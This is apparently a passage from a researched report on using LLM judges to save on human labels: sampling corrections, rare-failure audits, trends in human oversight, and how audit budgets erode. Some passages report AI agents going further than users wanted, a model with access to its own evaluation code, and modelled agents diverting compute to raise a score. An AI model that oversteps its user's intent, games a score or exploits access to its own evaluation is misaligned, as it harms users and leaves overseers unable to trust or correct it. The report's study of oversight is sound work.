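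Human disagreement also limits the saving when the labels are preferences. If each person is right about 84% of the time, as estimated for the researchers in the Reddit summary project, even a judge that always picked the better summary would match a single person's choice only 84% of the time. When the two models are evenly matched, the correlation between the judge's choices and the person's is then 0.68, and each human label is worth 1.9 labels used without the judge. A fivefold saving is therefore realistic only where people rarely disagree and the judge is much more reliable than the model, for instance because checking an answer is far easier than producing it.

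The measured savings are mostly smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues estimated the best possible factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. It stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, taking it slightly above two for one more model, Llama 3 70B. In the earlier studies they review, the correction rarely made human labels go more than 1.5 times as far. These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the theorem applies equally to today's best models because it concerns how the judge compares with the model it is judging.

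Without any correction, the judge's ranking can be badly wrong. If every model under test correctly answers all the yes-or-no questions that the judge gets right, the models differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each correct answer to those questions as wrong, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order. Real results are less extreme, but the order changed considerably when Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of MMLU, judged the ten best models on that test.

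### Labelling some answers more often than others

The factor-of-two limit assumes that every answer is equally likely to go to a person. A team can do better by sending people more of the answers on which the judge is likely to be wrong, as long as it records each answer's probability of selection. If an answer had a 10% chance of selection, the team counts the human–judge gap on it ten times, once for that answer and nine times for similar answers that nobody checked.

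According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the probability of checking a reply should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the judge is wrong on 2% of 8,000 easy replies and 40% of 2,000 hard ones. With 1,000 human labels, the team should check about 6% of the easy replies and 26% of the hard ones. This makes the correction as precise as about 1,670 randomly chosen labels would. Choosing labels this way would gain nothing over random selection if the judge were equally unreliable on all replies.

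The team has to guess where the judge goes wrong before it has the labels, and a bad guess can make the estimate much less accurate. The variance includes the judge's squared error divided by the probability of selection, so mistakes on replies that people rarely check add the most. Suppose a team trusts the judge on 5,000 of 10,000 replies and checks only 1% of those, but the judge is wrong on 50 of them, always by passing a bad reply. These mistakes inflate the judge's pass rate by half a point. There is a 60% chance that people see none of the 50, in which case the estimate stays half a point too high and the error range is misleadingly narrow. If they see one, it counts 100 times and lowers the estimate by a full point, leaving it half a point too low. The method is right on average, but these mistakes throw off every individual estimate by at least half a point. Setting a minimum probability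 of, say, 5% for every reply makes errors this large much rarer.

Simpler stratified sampling, which divides the answers into groups and labels some of each, has similar benefits and risks. In tests by Dorner and colleagues, adding a judge to stratified sampling still rarely cut the number of labels needed to evaluate the best models by more than half.

The same idea applies to leaderboards, which rank many models by human preferences. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) combines human choices with a judge's predictions. It also derives a rule for which comparisons to send to people, so that the error ranges on the ranking are as narrow as the budget allows. The method does not rely on the Bradley–Terry formula because that formula can give a biased ranking when preferences run in a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). Average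 win rates are still well defined in that case.

### Ruling out rare, severe failures

Averages are a poor measure of failures that are rare but serious, such as giving a lethal dose of a medicine. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A team that finds no failures in 300 checks can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

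To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 checks without a failure, which cost $150,000 at $5 each. Allowing for one failure raises this to about 47,400 checks and $237,000. If reviewers notice only 80% of severe failures, the team needs 37,500 checks even with no failures found.

The model also has to be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass. One that fails once in 20,000 conversations is well within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 checks without a failure. At one failure in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

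A judge seems the obvious way to reduce the cost, and for common failures it can. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small human sample to estimate how often a judge flags bad answers (its true positive rate, TPR) and good ones (its false positive rate, FPR). If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, the judge should flag this share of answers when the model is exactly at the limit:

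FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The team has the judge grade a large sample and certifies the model if the share flagged is below this figure by a margin that allows for the uncertainty in both rates.

Feng and colleagues also work out when this beats using the human labels alone. A judge that flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones helps if the model's true failure rate is 20% and the limit is 25%. If the failure rate is 2% and the limit is 5%, the same judge makes the test weaker, and it would need a false positive rate below about 0.5% to be useful. As failures become rarer, false alarms come to outnumber the real failures the judge catches. If 1 in 10,000 answers is a failure, the judge's false positive rate would have to be about as low, and the team would need tens of thousands of human labels to confirm it. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations lose accuracy when failures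 are rare.

It is cheaper to use the judge as a filter and have people check what it flags. Suppose a judge reads 40,000 conversations for $400 and flags 1% of them. People check those 400 for $2,000 and find no severe failures. If the judge catches 80% of severe failures, this is equivalent to people checking 32,000 conversations and finding none, which is enough to rule out a severe failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The total cost is $2,400.

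This result depends on the judge catching 80% of failures. If it catches only 20%, the same result rules out only rates above about 1 in 2,700. To measure the catch rate, the team would need many real failures, and it has hardly any. It can write artificial ones, but these may be easier for the judge to catch. The team could avoid assuming anything about the judge by also labeling a sample of unflagged conversations, but that again takes about 30,000 labels, because 99% of conversations are unflagged.

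Stratified sampling saves more if the team knows where a failure can occur. A wrong dose, for example, can only appear in a conversation that mentions a medicine. If 5% of conversations do, an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means a rate of 1 in 500 among them, which the team can rule out with 1,500 failure-free checks for $7,500. The result is misleading if the search for medicine names misses misspellings and slang, because the checks don't cover the conversations it left out. The team can test the search by having people read a few hundred of those conversations to see whether any mention a medicine. Missed mentions are much more common than wrong doses, so a small sample is enough to show whether the search misses many of them.

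### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

All these methods keep some people in the process. A team may also want to know whether a judge could replace an annotator on a particular task. High agreement with the majority vote doesn't show that it could, because individual annotators disagree with the majority too.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a test that leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how well that person and the judge agree with the remaining annotators. The judge wins a comparison if it agrees with them at least as well as the person does, after an allowance for the judge's lower cost. If the judge wins at least half of the comparisons, the team can justify using it. The test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens when thousands of crowdworkers each do a few tasks.

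Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement. Their test works like this:

1. Collect about 100 random items from the task, with at least three human labels each, and have the judge label them too.
2. Measure how well people agree, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If it is below 0.2, stop, because there is too little shared judgement to preserve.
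3. Draw a new set of the same size from the items, allowing repeats, and pick three human labels for each. Make a second version in which the judge's label replaces one of the three at random.
4. Compute the agreement in both versions, and repeat the draw many times.
5. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, replacing a person increases disagreement by less than 10%.

If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must stay above 0.56 when the judge is included. At $5 a label, the 300 human labels cost $1,500.

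Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. When each model used the best of five kinds of prompt, the figure rose to 47%. Some of that increase may be luck, since a bad judge gets up to five chances to pass. A team should choose the judge and its prompt on one set of labels and run the final test on another, as Feng and colleagues advise.

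The test uses human agreement as its standard, so a judge that shares the annotators' mistakes will pass. A judge can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators, so Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group whose views matter.

The test also replaces only one person in three. If the judge replaces everyone, nobody is left to offset its errors, and a small preference for one company's style would shift every comparison involving that company's models. A team that uses a judge that passes the test to compare models should therefore keep buying a small random sample of human labels for each model, both to correct the scores and to check the judge over time.

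## What the record shows about human involvement over time

When an AI judge passes a test like this, a team has good reason to give it work that people used to do, especially since AI labels cost less than human ones. Each substitution may look sensible, but enough of them could gradually remove people from oversight altogether, even if nobody chose that outcome.

Testing this claim requires four measures: spending on human work, the number of human labels, the human share of all labels, and the human share of consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model or let an AI agent delete a file. These can move in different directions. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 comparisons from crowd workers at $2 each one year. A few years later, it buys 2,000 specialist grades at $200 each and 2 million AI labels at $0.01 each. Its spending on human work has doubled, but the number of human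 labels has fallen by 98%, and their share of all labels has dropped from 100% to 0.1%. The same committee may still decide whether to release each model.

### Label counts in published training recipes

Some developers publish how many preference labels they used. The table leaves out example answers written for the model to imitate:

| Model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for each of 33,000 prompts | None reported |
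| Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022) | 135,000 comparisons on helpfulness | 183,000 comparisons on harmlessness |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | 1.4 million comparisons | None reported |
| Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA, 2024) | 10,000 pairs of rated answers | About 300,000 pairs in the largest stage, some labelled by checking answers |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Used, but total not disclosed | Not disclosed |
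| Tülu 3 8B (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | None in the preference data | About 270,000 pairs |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | Not disclosed | 66,000 comparisons on helpfulness |

The human share has fallen in these recipes. NVIDIA reported that software generated more than 98% of the data it used to align Nemotron-4 340B. For its Olmo 3 reasoning model in 2025, the Allen Institute assumed that a larger Qwen model's answer was better than a smaller one's, instead of having people or an AI judge each preference pair. This method did very well with DPO in the experiments on choosing pairs.

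The number of human labels is harder to judge, partly because developers count different things. InstructGPT's rankings contain 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, or between 200,000 and 1.2 million in total. NVIDIA's 10,000 pairs contain about 20,000 answers, and at least three people scored each answer on five qualities, giving at least 300,000 scores. The number of human labels therefore fell by more than 99% from Llama 2 to Nemotron-4 340B if each pair counts as one label, but by about 79% if each score does.

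The table also compares different companies with different budgets, so it does not show how any one developer changed over time. Contrary to the table's trend, NVIDIA's human preference data grew. Its 2025 dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has more than 40,000 comparisons, four times as many as its predecessor.

The entries missing from the table matter more than those in it. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. He adds that many new teams skip human data because it is complicated and expensive to collect, and use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead. Public recipes therefore come disproportionately from teams with little human data, while the companies that spend the most on human feedback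 disclose the least about it. The fall in the human share is well documented for open models but only plausible for others.

### Spending on human work

Spending has risen steeply, at least with the suppliers whose figures are public. The best evidence comes from Mercor, the company that hired Katya. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (The Information, July 2026) reported from financial documents that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year. About 91% of that, $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents.

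The report describes the $614 million as 70% more than Mercor's revenue for the whole of 2025. Some later accounts, including *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reported this as 70% year-on-year growth, which greatly understates the increase. Revenue for 2025 must have been about $361 million, or $30 million a month, and the average for the first half of 2026 was $102 million a month, more than three times as much. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, put Mercor's annualised gross revenue at $3 billion by the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025.

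Contractors receive only part of the gross revenue that customers pay. According to 茄子, Mercor pays about two-thirds to its contractors, which would be roughly $410 million for the half-year. Mercor told 凤凰网 that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that number held throughout the half-year, they earned an average of about $525 each per week, or ten to eleven hours' pay at the market's median advertised rate of $50 an hour.

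That proportion may not last. Mercor's gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. If contractors' pay remains its main cost, Mercor's revenue will have to grow by about half to keep payments to people at their current level. Spending on human data could therefore rise even as the amount of human work falls.

Mercor may be taking business from its rivals, so its growth is also weak evidence about the whole market. But its competitor Surge AI is large too, with 2024 revenue of about $1.2 billion, according to a Forbes interview cited in 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature on AI data companies. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, wrote that each leading AI lab was spending roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation. Revenue elsewhere would have to fall a lot for the industry to shrink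 while Mercor grew.

The figure for China is weaker because it is a second-hand estimate from people who sell to the market it describes. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Forbes got the number from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

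The known sales account for only a small part of the total. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, reports that Chinese labs provided about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue, which is at most $12 million, and that another supplier, AfterQuery, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. If Mercor's sales continued at that rate for a year, the two companies would together bring in about $100 million from Chinese customers. Surge AI and the other suppliers would have to sell the remaining $400 million.

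虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese data trade, puts China's core budget for high-end data at between just over 1 billion and 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. This and the $500 million estimate could both be right if the larger figure includes simpler work. A reasonable estimate of the Chinese total is a few hundred million dollars, give or take a factor of two.

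Vendors' revenue also excludes work that developers do themselves. In an account quoted by bayesiansapien (2026), Lambert found that researchers at Chinese labs spend meaningful time building training environments, because much of the data on sale is poor. According to a source cited by 硅星人, nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers work on data. Model makers may also have research groups label data while those groups wait for computing time. A developer that replaced a contractor with its own staff would therefore seem, judging by vendors' revenue, to have cut its human labelling.

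### From preference choices to tasks and environments

Spending can rise while labels become scarcer because developers now buy different kinds of work. For $614 million, a developer could buy 307 million crowd comparisons at $2 each, or about 3 million specialist grades at $200 each. Mercor sells little that resembles crowd comparisons. Its vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told 硅星人 that workers used to sort spam and mark stop signs in photographs, then picked the best of several chatbot answers, and that people with doctorates now write solutions and set the criteria for grading them.

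A typical order today is for reinforcement learning data, which has three parts: a task for the model to attempt, a simulated software environment in which it can act, and a verifier that decides how well it did. Entering invoices in an expenses system is easy to verify because the amounts and dates either match or do not. 硅星人 gives a harder example, in which a boss writes only that he wants to see someone in Shanghai next week and asks for help arranging it. The supplier has to build an email account, a calendar and a booking system that all respond to what the model does. An expert then has to list the criteria for a good trip, and such lists can have more than a hundred items.

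People build some of these environments by acting out a job. Workers told 凤凰网 about projects in which lawyers, teachers or bankers act as a team at an invented company and produce a hundred or more documents. One team spent days on a fictional mining company that was considering a move into data centres. A second team then used the documents to write problems that the model could not solve, along with rubrics and ideal answers.

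The human share of labels is a poor guide to human influence when people write the grading criteria and a model applies them. EconoTimes describes a Mercor project in which specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a large Qwen model, whose success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. Suppose each task had 22 criteria, the average in an expert-written test that 硅星人 describes, and the model tried each task 16 times. A single pass through the tasks would produce about 679,000 automated verdicts and no human ones, even though a person chose every criterion.

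It is not known how much of the spending buys such work and how much still buys preference labels. Forbes gave no separate figure for environments in the Chinese total, and the revenue reported for Mercor covers all its work for model makers. The direction of the spending is clearer than the amount. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which 茄子 describes as a specialist in reinforcement learning environments. 茄子 adds that some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in certain areas. Mercor argues that experts will remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law, though it has an obvious interest in that being true.

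Most of the visible demand is for data that improves capability. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that labs want models that can do economically valuable work. Roko's Basilisk reports that Tencent tried to buy data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Some of the money serves alignment, as when Katya graded a chatbot's tone. A legal rubric that penalises invented citations makes a model both more useful and more honest, so its cost can't be divided neatly between capability and alignment. Mercor's revenue is therefore not a good measure of what developers spend on overseeing their models.

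Some work bought as human feedback also involves little human judgement. 凤凰网 interviewed a retail specialist whose job was to write problems that would defeat a chatbot. As her time allowance for each problem fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT for ideas, and used another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI. In China, 虎嗅网 describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through several subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5% of the items were carefully labelled and the other 95% were padding. In these cases cost pressure did reduce human judgement without the buyer choosing it, and the buyer's records would have shown no change in spending or in the number of labels.

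### Who reviews agents and evaluations

Training data shows who taught a model but not who supervises it. The most direct public evidence on supervision is about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks its user for permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can choose to approve everything automatically.

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how people use these settings. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the tool for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many of them seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to watching for trouble.

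The comparison is between users with different amounts of experience, so part of the gap may come from who keeps using the tool. It also counts sessions, which may contain anything from a spelling correction to a change in a payment system. Even so, human approval by this measure falls as people gain experience, with no change in the price of a label.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. This figure alone does not show that users had stopped reading the requests, because careful users would also approve 93% if that share of the proposed actions were harmless. Anthropic nevertheless gave approval fatigue as a reason for introducing an automatic mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous. In a test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the reviewing model missed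 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. There is no matching figure for tired users, so it is unclear whether the automatic mode made oversight better or worse.

The evidence from evaluations is mixed. For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors helped to write 48,562 criteria for judging answers to 5,000 conversations. A language model applies the criteria, so every score depends on the doctors' judgement, but no doctor has to read a new model's answers.

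Decisions can also come to depend more on human judgement when automated tests stop being informative, as happened when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests of its ability to do AI research that they could no longer rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. The system card, the safety report published with the model, relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. This was weak evidence, because by the rule for rare failures, no positive answers among 16 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 17% even in a random sample, and these were employees of the company whose model was under review.

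The same system card records a move in the opposite direction. Anthropic said that time pressure had led its staff to use Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit such access.

Human audits of automated graders still find serious faults, even in programming, the standard example of a field where software can replace human judgement. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after a review found substantial defects in 82 of 138 problems (59.4%). The review covered problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole test would be lower. Many of the defects were in the checking code, which rejected solutions that worked.

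These cases do not show whether the human share of consequential decisions is rising or falling. People individually approve fewer of an agent's actions as they get used to it, but staff decided an important question about a new model through a survey. Nobody publishes a count of such decisions, and a total would make little sense unless releasing a model counted for far more than editing a file.

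### Reviewers replaced by AI

Three cases from 2025 show companies cutting the number of people who review AI systems or products, with different explanations.

The clearest replacement was at Meta. In May, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments for changes to its apps. Human reviewers previously had to approve such changes. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, to simplify decision-making, and that people would still handle new and complex ones. The main gain for product teams was speed. Meta explicitly chose this change, so it does not fit the idea that human review disappears without anyone choosing to remove it.

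The second case involves people who rated answers from Google's AI products. In September, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor, had laid off more than 200 of them. Documents seen by Wired suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. The workers suspected that they were training their replacement, but the company told those it laid off only that the project was winding down. The layoffs are consistent with the claim that cheap AI labels displace people, but they don't prove that AI labels were the cause.

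The explanation was different again at xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Business Insider reported in September that it had dismissed at least 500 data annotators, about a third of the team. They were mostly generalists, and xAI said it would increase its number of specialist annotators tenfold. If it did, the number of human labels might well have fallen while spending on people rose, as with the invented developer at the start.

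These cases became news because people lost their jobs. A team that never hires reviewers for a new product attracts no attention, and such omissions may be more common than layoffs.

### Separating cost from other causes

Over the same few years, labels became cheaper, AI labellers improved, and work moved towards tasks that software can check. Each of these changes reduces the human share of labels, so a falling share is weak evidence for any one of them.

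Better tools would have replaced some human labels regardless of cost. Lee and colleagues got better results on harmlessness from AI labels than from human ones. Tasks with checkable answers can do without a labeller altogether. DeepSeek trained R1's mathematical reasoning largely with rules that compare the final answer with a known one, which requires neither a human nor an AI judge.

The best evidence that cost reduced human involvement is Lambert's remark that new teams skip human data because it is difficult and expensive to collect. But many of those teams could never have afforded human labels, so cheap AI labels may have let them train models they would otherwise not have trained. In that case, the human share of feedback across the industry would fall even though no human labelers were replaced.

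The growth in spending suggests that developers are not simply cutting costs. In the earlier calculation of how many labels to buy, a fall in price changed the best total budget very little, but a rise in the value of better models changed it a lot. Developers that pay for lawyers and physicists appear to think that expert judgement has become more valuable to them. We can't tell from this whether they value it equally for oversight, where the benefit may go to people outside the company.

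A better test would follow one company through a change in its budget while its tools and tasks stayed the same. Failing that, an observer could look at which tasks companies stop using people for. If companies first remove people from tasks that AI does as accurately, better tools can explain the change. If they also remove people from tasks that AI does clearly worse, cost or haste is a more likely cause. Telling these apart requires accuracy figures for people and AI on the same items, before and after the change. Anthropic did not give these figures for its automatic mode, and Meta did not give them for its risk reviews.

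In most of these cases the scarce resource was time or attention, not money for labels. Meta wanted faster decisions, Anthropic's evaluators were short of time, and Claude Code's users were tired of clicking. Cheaper human labels would not solve these problems. Meta's plan and Anthropic's automatic mode were company policies that someone had to approve, whereas the rise in automatic approval from 20% to over 40% of sessions came from many users changing their own settings. That rise is the closest thing in this record to people leaving oversight without anyone deciding that they should.

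## How a budget can cut human labels too far, and how to notice

A developer can lose sight of how well an LLM judge works through a series of cuts that each look reasonable. The argument has four steps:

1. The judge agrees with people on most items. For example, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an AI judge of whether agents have completed tasks on a computer. It agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.
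2. Most human labels therefore only confirm the judge's verdict, so each extra label seems to add little and the developer buys fewer.
3. The developer's estimate of agreement comes to rest on fewer labels, and eventually on old ones.
4. The judge becomes less accurate, perhaps because the model it grades has changed, and the developer has too few recent labels to notice. The old figure still looks good, so it continues to justify the small budget.

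Suppose a judge grades a million answers every quarter, and people label 1,000 of them, drawn at random, for $5,000. They agree with the judge on 900. Second opinions on the other 100 find that the judge was wrong in only half of them. The developer has paid $100 for each of the 50 mistakes it found, so a cut looks sensible. But a smaller sample is less likely to reveal a later fall in agreement from 90% to 85%:

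| Random labels per quarter | Cost | Margin of error at 90% | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5,000 | ±1.9 points | Over 99% |
| 250 | $1,250 | ±3.7 points | About 80% |
| 100 | $500 | ±5.9 points | About 50% |
| 25 | $125 | ±11.8 points | About 25% |

Evidence for the last two steps is thin, partly because a developer that has stopped checking has no figures to publish. But in the self-labelling experiment by Wang and colleagues, the labels were getting worse before test scores dropped sharply, so regular random checks of the labels could have revealed the problem earlier.

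### Why a confident judge makes human labels look worthless

A developer might try to prevent this by estimating what a human label is worth before cutting the budget. That doesn't help if the estimate relies on the judge's own confidence. Suppose acting on a wrong verdict costs L, the judge gives a probability c that its verdict is right, and a person is right with probability h. If the developer trusts c, a person's label can improve the decision only when h is higher than c:

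Estimated value = L × max(0, h − c)

The real value depends on a, the judge's actual accuracy on such items:

Real value = L × max(0, h − a)

If L is $100 and people are right 90% of the time, the two values can be far apart:

| Judge's confidence | Judge's accuracy | Estimated value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | $10 | $10 |
| 95% | 95% | $0 | $0 |
| 95% | 70% | $0 | $20 |
| 99% | 50% | $0 | $40 |

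Even if people never made mistakes, the estimate would be L × (1 − c), which approaches zero as the judge becomes more certain, regardless of how accurate the judge is.

Adding a second AI model as a checker can hide the problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when the two share blind spots. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of items, and a second model checks every verdict and never flags a correct one. If the checker misses 20% of the mistakes, it flags 8% of the verdicts and leaves 2% wrong. If it misses 90% of them, it flags only 1% and leaves 9% wrong, but a team that counted flags would prefer this result because there are fewer of them.

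Catalini and colleagues assume this effect is large but do not measure it. Some AI judges are also much better than others. The judge of computer tasks almost never passed a failed task, while one earlier judge passed at least 45% of failed tasks and another at least 22%. But a developer needs human labels to find out which kind of judge it has, and a random sample of them gives an estimate of *a* to use in place of *c*.

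### Benefits that the calculation omits

Value-of-information calculations average only over possibilities the team has listed. If nobody has thought of a kind of failure, the calculation assigns it zero probability and therefore no value to looking for it. A person reading the answers may still notice it, especially if the label form has a space for problems the rubric doesn't mention.

The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the company, unless someone adds it. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a company adds checks until one more would cost as much as the company's own share of the harm that check would prevent. Suppose the cost of each extra check rises in proportion to the number already done, while each check prevents the same amount of harm. A company that bears 20% of the harm will then do only 20% of the checking that would be best for everyone. Catalini and colleagues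 expect companies to keep paying experts where liability is high, as in healthcare and finance, and to use unchecked AI where harm is spread thinly.

Accountability is harder to price. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that AI agents often reduce the cost of producing work more than the cost of defending it. It adds that better tools should help where checking is difficult only because nobody has invested in them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using automated monitoring to direct people to the cases that need judgement, with a named person making the decision.

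Finally, buying labels keeps skilled reviewers in practice. Catalini and colleagues describe this with a simple equation:

Change in skill = practice − d × skill

Suppose reviewers' skill fades at a rate of 20% a year without practice, and their current practice just offsets this. If a company cuts that practice by 80%, their skill falls to about 64% of its original level after three years and eventually to 20%. If the company later finds a fault in its judge, it can restore the budget in a day, but the reviewers' skill will take longer to recover.

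As evidence that this is already happening, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That figure covers far more work than reviewing AI outputs. They also point out that experts' corrections become training data for the systems that may replace those experts. Their main remedy is simulated practice. A developer could have its reviewers regularly judge old cases with known answers, which would also show how accurate the reviewers are.

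### Whether anyone would resist

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument from one company to society. It argues that as AI outperforms people at more kinds of work, companies and governments will replace human participation piece by piece, and institutions will slowly stop serving human interests. The paper draws on earlier predictions that competition will push institutions to automate for speed and to prefer dealing with other automated institutions. Catalini expects similar pressure. According to MIT Sloan, he thinks calls to limit AI to assisting people are unlikely to hold up in practice.

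Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback loops that make the problem worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so conflict could redirect or reverse the process. This objection is strong for layoffs, which people can see, but weaker for label budgets, because outsiders can't oppose a cut from 1,000 audit labels to 25 if they never hear about it.

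Markets may also provide some restraint on misaligned AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing capacity from useful work to raising a score their owners don't value. When agents divert more, companies have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they hire less and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the next unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives an agent that cares partly about profit more reason to do it. The restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would reduce profits but not the score.

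Pinter finds that spending more on verification does not necessarily make people better off, because when every company does it, wages rise and undo part of the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still help. Catalini and colleagues' core model leaves out this kind of adjustment because it treats wages and verification budgets as given. Pinter took his illustrative parameter values from AI models' assessments, so his results show that market restraint is possible, but not how strong it is.

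### When fewer human checks work better

Some human checks can be removed with almost no loss. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compares people with the model that reviews actions in automatic mode. The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the reviewing model caught 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the model had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

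Testers also grew less attentive, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic has an interest in a result that favours its product. Even so, people would have to catch dangerous commands several times as often in real work to match the model.

People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Users may have rejected many of those plans for reasons other than safety. Still, a company that had its reviewers review plans instead of individual commands could get better oversight from fewer human decisions.

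Careless checking can also be rational. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses between doing a task, giving it to an AI, and giving it to an AI and checking the result. In one version of the paper's example, the worker gains 8 units from success, loses 6 from failure, and loses 2.5 to the effort of doing the task. The worker succeeds 75% of the time, so doing the task is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.

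If the AI succeeds 57% of the time, using it without checking is worth 1.98, so the worker does the task without it. At 58% it is worth 2.12, and a worker who is slow at finding errors will give the AI every task and check none of its work. A one-point improvement in the AI therefore cuts the success rate from 75% to 58%. The employer loses heavily if it values success more than the worker does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also treats skimming as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, and describes research in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were clearer. Making checks easier may therefore help more than requiring more of them.

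Competition can raise the demand for human judgement as well. In work by Agrawal and colleagues, better AI tools make flexible human judgement more valuable and full automation less likely. Catalini and colleagues disagree, because they expect AI to learn that judgement from data about how experts work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even if software could check every output perfectly, people would still have to specify what they want in the novel part of the work. If that part stays at 10% of the work, doubling the work doubles the human effort needed. People would then still write tasks and rubrics, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the judge that applies the rubrics.

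### The size of a minimum audit

The simplest safeguard is a fixed minimum of random human audits that managers can't cut when the judge looks good. Suppose agreement has been 90% and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of labels it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 252

About 250 labels at $5 each cost roughly $1,250. The developer expects 25 disagreements and can raise the alarm at 33 or more. That rule gives a false alarm about 6% of the time and detects a fall in agreement to 85% about 81% of the time.

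The minimum should be a number of labels, not a percentage of output, because 250 labels measure agreement about as well for 10 million answers as for 10,000. People can measure the average quality of AI work from a sample even though, as Catalini and colleagues point out, they can't inspect a rapidly growing volume of it item by item.

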